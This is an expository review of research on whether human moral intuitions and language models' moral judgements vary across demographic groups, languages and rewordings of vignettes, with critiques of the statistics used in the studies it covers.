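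Disagreement within a single group can be enough to cast doubt on the reliability of moral intuitions, without any demographic comparison. In a country where 51% would push the man, at least 49% of people are wrong about the footbridge case. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, accepts this kind of reasoning. He argues that people everywhere are torn over the same questions, and that the tension is not peculiar to one culture. Even if intuitions are as stable as he claims, that would not show that they are reliable. A whole species can share a mistake, and Knobe himself notes that framing effects recur across many cultures.

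A group difference can add evidence about why people judge as they do. It supports the restrictionist argument only if the groups were answering the same question and the cause of the difference has nothing to do with the truth, and either condition may not be met.

Knobe gives an example in which cultural groups probably responded to different features of a case. Americans tend to say that someone who knowingly causes a side effect did so intentionally if the effect is harmful, but not if it is helpful. Participants in some Pacific societies did not show this asymmetry when the person was a high chief. When the researchers replaced the chief with a commoner, Samoan and ni-Vanuatu participants were much less likely to call the helpful side effect intentional. The researchers concluded that deference to chiefs explained the difference, and that people's idea of intentional action was much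 the same across cultures.

Awad and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from social pressure, which would be more troubling. Willingness to sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Other research has found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and losing a friend is worse where friends are hard to replace. This pressure might only stop people from saying what they think, in which case the survey differences are weak evidence about their intuitions. Or it might change what they think, so that their moral verdicts depend partly on how easily they could find new friends, which seems irrelevant to whether the sacrifice is right. The data are consistent with both possibilities.

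The statistics on sex differences similarly do not show whether women's stronger aversion to harm is a bias. A critic may regard it as one, but an intuitionist may reply that people recognise wrongdoing through this aversion, and that men have too little of it.

A Daily Nous reader proposed agreeing on how large a difference must be to count, and Knobe replied that the dispute was not mainly about effect size. That is fair for his own examples, where both sides accept that cultures differ only slightly, but size is hard to ignore in moral cases. The restrictionist argument for discarding a verdict requires a gap large enough to affect many judgements. Knobe's argument requires gaps to be small compared with the disagreement within each group, and the 29-point gap between American and Chinese respondents is not.

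### Students, volunteers and whole populations

Sampling can make moral judgements look more or less stable across cultures than they are. Students in different countries may resemble each other because they are students, and samples from different countries may differ because of how researchers recruited them. Gold and colleagues' Chinese participants had chosen to live in Britain, and 54 of the 61 were women. Gold and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. They also included other foreigners who were not native English speakers, 69% of whom clicked the switch, which makes language and living abroad less likely explanations for the Chinese participants' responses. However, the Chinese participants were still not representative of China.

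Awad and colleagues' sample is far larger than Ahlenius and Tännsjö's, but it consists of people who chose to visit a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of their sample may have raised approval of pushing the man. More visitors of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not remove any such bias. Ahlenius and Tännsjö's random samples are therefore better evidence about national levels of approval.

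There is little evidence from outside industrial societies. Stich and Machery list five studies of rural Mayans, which had 30 or 31 participants each and only partly reproduced the difference between the switch and footbridge cases. With 30 people, an approval rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. They also list a study with 215 participants that reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a farming population in Nicaragua. They knew of no studies of philosophical intuitions and race.

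## Demographic cues given to a language model

A demographic cue is information in a prompt about the age, sex, nationality or other group of the person judging or the person judged. Researchers have added such cues to moral questions in three ways:

- They tell the model who it is, with a persona prompt such as "You are a very religious person".
- They change the language of the question, on the assumption that a model answering in Hindi will draw on what Hindi speakers have written.
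- They change who appears in the vignette, for instance by making the person in danger eight years old instead of 70.

Giving a model a persona or changing the prompt's language is like running a survey that compares groups of respondents. Changing who appears in the vignette changes the case itself, so the comparable human study is an experiment in which people judge cases with different victims. A model could treat rich and poor victims alike and still misrepresent how rich and poor people answer.

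In most of these tests, models did not reproduce the differences between human groups. They erased some differences by giving nearly the same answer for everyone, and they exaggerated others, especially political ones.

### A thousand runs with one answer

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated psychology experiments on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 now only of historical interest. They started with the 28 studies in Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known experiments on people. They dropped 14 that relied on pictures, handwriting, comparisons between countries or other features unsuited to a text-only model, and ran each of the other 14 about 1,000 times.

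They could analyse only eight of these 14 studies. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight (37.5%) and the Many Labs 2 finding in three, though not the same three. The human participants in Many Labs 2 had reproduced the original finding in four. With so few studies, the difference between three and four is weak evidence about whether the model is a worse substitute than a fresh sample of people.

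The six studies that Park and colleagues could not analyse are more informative. In each, the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs, which left too little variation for the planned statistics. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had only one right answer. One of the six studies included the footbridge case, and the model called pushing the man impermissible in all 1,030 runs, whereas 17% of the 6,842 people in Many Labs 2 called it permissible. In the switch case, the model called the diversion permissible in 36% of runs.

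Running one prompt a thousand times is more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people, so this uniformity is not surprising by itself. Park and colleagues therefore ran the footbridge case again with random descriptions of the respondent, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. The model still called the push impermissible in all 982 runs. At the 17% approval rate found in Many Labs 2, it would have called the push permissible in about 167. Park and colleagues had no human approval rates for each description, but those rates cannot all be zero if 17% of people overall approve. The model's answers to this question showed none of the differences that may exist between groups.

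Some of the other uniform answers came from the order of the options. When Park and colleagues reversed the options, six of nine "correct answers" persisted. The model described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order and as strongly liberal in 99.3% with the reverse order. It was choosing the last option on the list. The footbridge verdict did not change when the options were reversed, so option order does not explain it.

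### How a model can both flatten and exaggerate

A model that hardly distinguishes between groups can still exaggerate a difference between them. Suppose that it always gives the verdict that most members of a group would give. These invented approval rates show what happens:

| | Group A, people | Group B, people | Gap between people | Gap in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dilemma | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0 points |
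| Second dilemma | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 100 points |

In the first dilemma, most people in both groups approve, so the model approves every time and the 30-point gap disappears. In the second, the majorities disagree, so the model turns a small difference between the groups into total opposition. The model also removes all disagreement within each group. If most human gaps are like the one in the first dilemma, the model will understate the differences between groups on most questions and greatly exaggerate them on a few.

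A model that always gave the majority answer would do worse where people are divided. It would be off by five percentage points if 95% of people agreed and by 40 if 60% did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families. Their judgements were close to people's on dilemmas where people largely agreed, and differed more as agreement fell.

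Stereotypes can also arise when a model gives too much weight to the traits that make a group distinctive. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, illustrate this with red hair. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so people come to think of it as typical of the Irish even though most of them don't have it.

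Jeoung and colleagues looked for the same error in models' descriptions of US political parties. Let *R* and *D* be the average answers that Republicans and Democrats give about themselves. The model's estimate for Republicans is then

estimate = (1 + γ)*R* − γ*D*

The estimate is accurate when γ is zero, but a positive γ means the model places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. If the model distorts its estimate for Democrats in the same way, the estimated gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one, so a γ of 0.5 doubles the gap.

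The moral benchmark was 919 people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The average γ was 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.45 for Gemini Pro, 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for Llama 2 70B. It was −0.33 for Llama 3 8B, which understated the difference. γ also varied a lot between the five values. The models (apart from Llama 3 8B) clearly exaggerated Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority, but distorted their concern for care and purity very little.

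People exaggerate party differences too. On ten political issues, human estimates of where the parties stand gave a γ of 0.44, compared with 0.59 to 1.66 for the models. Jeoung and colleagues had no human estimates for the moral questionnaire, so their claim that models stereotype more than people do rests on the political issues. The question on those issues was about the Democratic or Republican Party, but the benchmark was what the party's supporters said about themselves. If a party's position is more extreme than its average voter's, an accurate answer about the party would look like a stereotype of its voters.

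### Political personas in driving dilemmas

The Moral Machine allows a closer comparison because more than 460,000 of its participants answered questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave matching personas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They used seven opposing pairs, such as a conservative and a progressive or a man and a woman, and 10,000 driving dilemmas. For each pair, they measured the distance between the two personas' nine preference scores and compared it with the distance between the corresponding groups of people.

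Age and sex made the most difference to people's answers and politics made little, whereas political personas stood out for their effect on the models. The distance between GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive was 0.48, and its other personas changed its answers much less. Its answers favoured sparing people of higher social status under the conservative persona and people of lower status under the progressive one. Every human group in the comparison, including progressives, leaned towards sparing people of higher status, so GPT-4o reversed progressives' actual preference as well as exaggerating a small political difference.

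Giving GPT-4o a persona did not reliably bring its judgements closer to people's. Its distance from people as a whole was 0.85 without a persona. For eight of the 14 personas, its distance from the matching group was larger than that, reaching 1.16 for the progressive persona. GPT-3.5 improved by the same measure for 13 personas, but its distance without a persona was larger than GPT-4o's, at 1.02.

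Kim and colleagues generated their dilemmas with Takemoto's method, which Oh and Demberg found to be unbalanced, so a persona that only made a model more inclined to choose "Case 1" would appear to change several moral preferences at once. Llama 2 gave a clear answer to 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but to only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so those persona scores describe a small and possibly unusual selection of dilemmas. GPT-4o answered about 90% or more with every persona, and its reversal on social status fits the politics of the two personas. This makes a preference for the label "Case 1" or "Case 2" a less likely explanation, though swapping the cases would test it directly.

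Personas had milder effects on judgements of dilemmas told by a narrator. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which tested models including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B, found that personas changed how much a model blamed the narrator but not whether it leaned towards blame. Female and nonbinary personas blamed the narrator less than male ones did, and 60-year-old personas did so more than younger ones. Political personas again differed most clearly. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal personas on care and fairness.

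These differences are in the same direction as those found in earlier psychological research on people. That is some evidence that the models have learnt real associations, but an exaggerated stereotype would match in direction too. Every model except Qwen3 blamed narrators more than people did, so a persona could reproduce the difference between two groups and still get both groups' verdicts wrong.

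### Estimating the values of 48 countries

Researchers can also ask a model to estimate a group's views instead of answering as a member of that group. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, did this for 48 countries and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They repeated each question ten times, ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro, and weighted the human answers to match each country's age and sex distribution.

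The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In most countries, the models also underestimated concern for equality and purity.

Such errors can shrink or exaggerate a difference between countries, depending on which country really scores higher. Suppose that people in a non-Western country average 4.2 out of 5 on purity and people in a Western country average 3.2. A model that estimates 3.8 and 3.4 shrinks the gap from 1.0 to 0.4. If the Western country had scored higher, the same two errors would have widened the gap. The finding shows that the models misstate national levels of moral concern, but not, by itself, that they make countries look more different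 than they are.

The models still underestimated non-Western concern when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages. The pattern also appeared with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Differences in how people use rating scales could still explain part of the result. If people in some countries choose high ratings more readily, a model could estimate their moral concern correctly and still predict their survey answers badly. The main survey was online, so it may have over-represented educated and internationally connected people.

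UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes Zewail's conclusion that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The results justify that advice for anyone who wants national averages from these models. However, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before 2025, so the errors may be larger or smaller in current models.

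### Asking in another language

Changing the language of a prompt gives a vaguer cue than naming a nationality, since English speakers, for example, live in both Canada and Nigeria. Translation may also change what a question means. But testing different languages is relevant to ordinary users, who write to chatbots in their own language and rarely give them a persona.

In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) gave a questionnaire about cultural values to three sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen, and Mixtral. They assigned the models 54 identities, combining nine nationalities, three ages and two sexes. The simulated nations differed much less from one another than real respondents from those nations did, and switching between English and Chinese changed the answers more than changing the nationality did. The questionnaire did not contain moral dilemmas, but the result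 is a clear example of a persona prompt understating national differences.

A model's answers can change with the language used without matching those of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral evaluations with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's answers varied between languages, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries. They were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found a similar pattern in tests of thinking style and emotion. Switching GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 between English and Chinese reproduced some known differences between North Americans and East Asians and reversed others.

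In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (May 2026), Powdthavee tested one reason why moral verdicts might depend on language. People who live with corrupt officials may judge a bribe less harshly, and models may learn this attitude from what those people write. In two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. The languages ranged from Danish, whose speakers live with very little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a lot.

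The prompts in the first experiment explicitly mentioned the institution involved. One asked whether it was acceptable to pay a government official informally to obtain a permit. Across 48,128 ratings, the language of the prompt explained less than 0.2% of the variation. Ratings differed between languages no more on these questions than on control questions about private matters, such as deceiving a friend.

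The second experiment added ambiguous vignettes, which described the same kinds of situation without stating that an institution had failed. Powdthavee measured how far the average rating of each vignette varied across the nine languages and made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous against explicit (the main planned test) | More variation in ambiguous cases, but not significant (p = .086) |
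| Ambiguous against control | Significantly more variation in ambiguous cases (p = .007) |
| Explicit against control | No significant difference (p = .142) |

Powdthavee concludes that languages carry traces of their speakers' experience, and that the training that makes models safe and consistent suppresses these traces when a prompt states the problem explicitly. The results do not establish this, because the claim about suppression requires ambiguous cases to vary more than explicit ones, and that difference was not statistically significant. A significant result for one kind of case and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two kinds differ.

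The translations could also make the ambiguous cases look more variable, even if institutions had no effect. Powdthavee used two translations of each explicit and control vignette but only one of each ambiguous vignette, and averaging over two translations reduces the effect of chance differences in phrasing.

The differences between languages also did not clearly follow differences between institutions. Across all nine languages, the correlation between the two in ambiguous cases was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee left out Chinese, but he made that choice after seeing the data and treats the result as a hypothesis for future work. One planned test found a stronger correlation in ambiguous cases than in explicit ones (p = .036). However, it treated the 36 pairs of languages as independent, although they come from only nine languages, so the evidence is weaker than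 the p-value suggests.

Powdthavee left out Chinese because of a gap between models that he attributes to political content moderation in that language. In the first experiment, DeepSeek's average rating for questions about institutions was 2.36 in Mandarin, compared with 2.84 for four Western models. In English the averages were closer, at 2.71 and 2.94. If his explanation is right, some differences between languages reflect a company's or government's rules about what a model may say rather than the moral views of the people who speak the language.

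The experiments had no human respondents. They compared the models with national indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, which do not measure people's moral judgements of bribery. The small difference between the models' ratings for Danish and Bengali could therefore greatly understate a strong disagreement between speakers of the two languages or accurately reflect a slight one. Asking speakers of each language to rate the same vignettes would show which.

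### Changing who is in danger

In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) ran the largest of these tests that vary who appears in a vignette, with 50,400 trials on nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3. In two dilemmas, the models chose whom to help, by giving one of three people a lift on a snowy night or rescuing one of three from the sea. In the other two, they chose whom to harm, by throwing one person out of a sinking hot-air balloon or choosing which of three people a car with failed brakes would hit.

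The people differed in age, gender, clothing, skin colour, race, looks or disability, or in two of these at once. Xu and colleagues report that the models tended to favour people described as modestly dressed, black, good-looking or disabled, and to disfavour those described as luxuriously dressed, "yellow", unpleasant-looking or non-disabled. The models most often declined to choose when the people differed in gender, skin colour or race, and they declined more often when the choice was whom to harm. The preference scores exclude these refusals.

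Much of this pattern could come from the order of the options. Xu and colleagues list the ages as 8, 35 and 70, the clothing as modest, stylish and luxury, the colours as black, white and yellow, and the looks from good to unpleasant. They used one fixed wording and do not mention shuffling the options. If the prompts kept the listed order, three of the four favoured descriptions came first and three of the four disfavoured ones came last. The exception is disability, where "non-disabled" came before "disabled".

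Order would also explain why the models chose differently in the two harmful dilemmas. In the balloon, they mostly threw out the 70-year-old and the luxuriously dressed person, who were both last in their lists. In the car, they mostly hit the eight-year-old and the modestly dressed person, who were both first. It is hard to think of a moral view that protects children in a balloon but sacrifices them on a road, whereas a model that tends to pick the last option in one prompt and the first in another would make these choices. Xu and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that the models' ethics depend on context.

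Some demographic attributes can give a legitimate reason to choose one person over another. Someone might rescue a disabled person from the sea first because she is less able to swim, or a child because he has more of his life ahead of him. Skin colour gives no such reason. Since each prompt forces a choice, a model could show impartiality only by choosing each person about equally often.

Xu and colleagues had no human benchmark and recommend comparing models with people in future work. The Moral Machine experiment, whose results Ahmad and Takemoto used to assess their models, measured human preferences about the sex, age, fitness and social status of the people at risk, but not their race, skin colour or disability. People in that experiment preferred to spare the young, so the models' choice to hit the eight-year-old is at odds with human judgement. For the other attributes, people would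 need to judge the same four dilemmas, with the descriptions in every order, to show whether these models match, exaggerate or reverse human prejudice.

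## Whether agreement with human averages survives rewording

A result in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) encouraged psychologists to consider using language models in place of human respondents. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 to rate 464 short scenarios from five published papers, with acts ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion.

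The researchers had doubted that a model's moral judgements would agree with people's, because many people thought morality was especially hard for machines to capture. In one of the five sets of scenarios, the correlation between the model's judgements and people's was above 0.93 for men, for women and for every age group. Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that if a model gives the answers people would give, researchers may not need to ask people.

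Dillion and colleagues were themselves more cautious. They called the correlation a single anecdote and recommended using models mainly to try out ideas and questions before a study with people. They also suggested that moral judgements might be unusually easy to predict because most depend on a few visible features, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. The model did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not.

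### Eight studies repeated on four models

A correlation over hundreds of unrelated acts does not show whether a model responds to an experiment as people do. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023) by repeating eight studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all of which are now outdated. The table shows how closely the models' average answers in each condition followed people's. It omits one study, on side effects, which had only two conditions.

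| Question in the study | Correlation with people, GPT-4 | Lowest among the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Is this deception forbidden, permissible or obligatory? | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| How relevant are harm, loyalty, purity and so on to right and wrong? | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Did someone break a rule by violating its text or its purpose? | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| How negligent was the agent? (one outcome shown) | 0.84 | 0.44 |
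| How negligent was the agent? (both outcomes shown) | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Did this person give valid consent? | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Did this person cause the outcome? | 0.68 | −0.01 |

Many of the human effects reappeared in the models. All four called a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one, and all four gave more weight to a rule's purpose when the purpose was morally good. The models most clearly failed to match people in the consent study. People rated consent as slightly more valid when someone could have thought carefully but didn't (6.38 out of 7) than when she did (5.98). The three models with usable answers did the reverse. Their answer may be the better judgement, since it is closer to the usual view in law and medical ethics.

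In the study of causation, people say a rule-breaker caused an outcome more than a rule-follower did if the outcome needed both their actions, but less if either action would have been enough. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro called the rule-breaker more of a cause in both situations. This pattern, in which a model reproduces an effect but misses the condition that reverses it, seems to be common. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

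The models also tended to show larger effects than people did. In the side-effects study, 82% of people called the harmful effect intentional and 23% called the helpful one intentional, compared with 100% and 0% for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. When respondents saw only one outcome, a bad outcome made people judge the agent more harshly by at most 0.83 standard deviations, whereas the significant effects in the models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Almeida and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' low variance, which inflates any effect measured in standard deviations. In the most extreme case, from *A moral Turing test*, the difference in endorsement between dilemmas like the switch case and dilemmas like the footbridge case was 0.69 standard deviations for people and 12.11 for text-davinci-003.

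### How a high correlation can hide a wrong effect

Suppose that people and two models rate four acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). The numbers are invented.

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing a stranger | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Returning a wallet | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Lying to a stranger | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Lying to a friend | −2.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
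| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether lying to a friend is judged worse than lying to a stranger. People rate lying to a friend one point worse, Model A rates it two points worse, and Model B rates it one point better. Both models' ratings still correlate very highly with people's, because most of the variation in ratings comes from the difference between good acts and bad ones, which both models get right.

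Low variance in a model's ratings exaggerates the effect further when it is measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points for individual human ratings and 0.5 for Model A's repeated ratings, the effect is 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 standard deviations for people and 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 for the model. Model A's effect is then twice as large as the human effect in points and six times as large in standard deviations.

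Real models make both kinds of error. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. Like Model A, ChatGPT tended to rate good acts higher than people did and bad acts lower.

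Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found errors of both kinds in a single experiment. In it, a physician either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one of their two comparisons, people's ratings of the physician's character across these four conditions correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Reporting the fraud raised people's ratings by 1.23 points on a six-point scale, and raised the models' ratings by between 0.62 (Llama) and 2.61 (gpt-oss-120b). Llama rated the physician no higher for going to the newspaper than for keeping quiet, although its correlation was 0.92.

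The models also explained the act differently from people. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more concerned with helping others than one who kept quiet, and as somewhat more hostile. Every model rated the physician who reported it as more concerned with helping, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Rescaling the models' ratings could correct an effect twice as large as the one in people, but not an effect that people do not show.

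### Changing one letter

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether the original agreement depended on the exact vignettes. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the 464 scenarios, so that the text stayed similar but described a different act. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 to +4. Four models rated both sets ten times, after seeing some rated examples. The researchers warned people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that surprising words were not mistakes.

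These five pairs show average ratings before and after the change:

| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon → running to win it | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
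| Setting traps to kill stray cats → to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

GPT-4o-mini's rating of copying changed more than people's did. But the model's average rating stayed on the same side of neutral in all 30 pairs, whereas people's crossed to the other side in eight.

Results for the full set include Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

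| | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

The correlations of 0.99 are less impressive than they look because the average human rating of every original act was clearly good or clearly bad, with none between −1.96 and 2.40. A program that rated every good act +3 and every bad act −3 would also have reached 0.99.

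The correlation between model and human ratings fell after rewording mostly because the models' ratings did not follow the change in meaning. Part of the drop came from a narrower range of human ratings, which lowers a correlation even if a model's errors stay the same size. The standard deviation of average human ratings across acts was about 1.3 points after rewording, compared with 2.9 before. This narrowing alone would have reduced the correlation only from 0.99 to about 0.95.

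Llama and Centaur came closer to people than the two GPT models did. Their ratings of the original and reworded acts correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people. Neither model's correlation differed significantly from people's after Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Both models did differ from people in another test, which compared how the new ratings related to the old ones. Centaur's extra training on human responses made almost no difference.

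### Two opposite faults

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) mentions a model's failure to notice that "shame" has become "shave", alongside evidence that formatting alone can greatly change a model's output. The failure to notice the changed word is the reverse of a framing effect, because the act changes and the verdict stays the same.

A model can be sensitive to irrelevant changes in presentation and still respond less than people do to changes in the act being judged. Relabelling the options changed a fifth of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to Oh and Demberg's driving dilemmas. When Schröder and colleagues changed the act itself, the same model's ratings moved only about half as far as people's.

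A model that ignored small changes of wording would pass every framing test, but it would also condemn a harmless act if the description differed by only a few words from that of a harmful one. A model that reacted strongly to any change would appear sensitive to meaning in the rewording test but fail the framing tests. To distinguish both from a model that follows meaning, researchers have to give people and models three versions of each vignette: the original, a paraphrase of the same act, and a small edit that describes a different act.

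A reliable judge must give stable verdicts when a case is reframed, but a judge whose verdicts are stable may still be unreliable. For example, Demaree-Cotton's consistency test cannot detect the error of someone who condemns both the shaming and the shaving, because those verdicts do not contradict each other.

### The reply, and newer models

Gray and several co-authors answered the criticism in June 2026 in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They object that many of the reworded vignettes made little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. If a question confuses people, a model's failure to match their average answer is weak evidence about how well it understands morality.

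The published ratings give this objection some support. People disagreed more about the reworded acts, with a typical standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 1.6 for the originals. Confused respondents may also choose the middle of the scale, which would look like a large change of judgement when the original act was clearly good or bad. But choosing the middle cannot move an average past it to the other side. In four pairs, people's average crossed neutral by more than a point, and only one of those reworded acts, about a mosquito, is absurd. The other three, about rats, running a marathon to win, and campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners, are easy to understand.

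Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 reworded scenarios, varying the help or harm caused, the victim's vulnerability and the agent's intention. They collected ratings from 727 people and tested GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3 32B. They report that models agree better with people on scenarios that people find clear, and that models can estimate which scenarios people will find confusing, which is useful for checking a questionnaire in advance. However, the models were poor at estimating their own errors, so a researcher cannot rely on a model to identify which of its ratings to trust.

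Their rewordings are also an easier test because they change the wording as well as the meaning. A model that relied on a few prominent words would often have new words to respond to, so good agreement on such scenarios would not show that a model can detect a single changed letter.

The same paper partly remedies low variance by asking the model directly how widely people's answers will vary, or what proportion will choose each answer. This reproduced the range of human responses better than asking the same question many times, but it does not help if the model has misinterpreted the act.

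Older evidence suggests that misreading becomes less common as models improve. In *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues reworded ethical scenarios so that harmless acts sounded bad and harmful ones sounded harmless. GPT-3 did poorly on them, and larger versions were more confident in their wrong answers, but GPT-4 later got most of them right. People also made many mistakes, often because they misread the text. This is a reason to expect current models to do better than GPT-4o-mini on the 30 pairs, but they would still need to be tested.

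Models still exaggerate some of the effects found in people. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (October 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao families on cases where one person helps another. People's ratings differed by 1.325 points between help that met a pressing need and help that came after the need had passed, and 10 of the models clearly exaggerated this difference. People also answered differently as the giver than as the person helped, and 11 of the models clearly understated that difference. A single correction that shrank or stretched all of a model's effects would therefore improve some and worsen others.

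### Whether the models had already read the vignettes

Schröder and colleagues argue that the original agreement arose because the scenarios contained word sequences common in the training data. Psychologists had published all of the scenarios, some as early as 2015. Dillion and colleagues had checked in 2023 whether GPT-3.5 had merely memorised the scenarios and concluded that it had not.

Almeida and colleagues provide evidence that prior exposure to a study is not necessary for agreement. GPT-4 matched people closely on the deception study, which was still a manuscript, as well as on famous older studies. Their results also count against the idea that exposure is enough to produce agreement, though they allow that it may be. The causation study had been in print since 2017, yet three of the four models' answers did not correlate significantly with people's. However, a model may have seen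 a vignette without seeing how people answered it.

The rewording experiment shows that the models relied too much on familiar wording, but it too leaves open whether that wording was familiar from the published vignettes or from ordinary text. A model that had memorised the vignettes would fail to account for the changes, but so would a model that had never seen them and had only learnt that cutting off an elder's beard usually appears in stories about humiliation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need pairs in which both the original and the altered version are new and unpublished. If a model matched people on the new originals but failed on the altered versions, memory of the vignettes could not explain its success.

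Training data aside, the vignettes may also have been easy because most of Schröder and colleagues' originals are one sentence long and contain little except what makes the act good or bad. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) examines how much a model's apparent moral competence depends on vignettes that pick out the relevant features in advance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and report that evaluations of models' ethics mostly check agreement with people on carefully curated scenarios. Someone who asks a chatbot about a real quarrel includes many irrelevant details and may leave out important ones, so agreement on one-sentence vignettes is weak evidence about the advice she will get.

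## When model answers support a claim about a population

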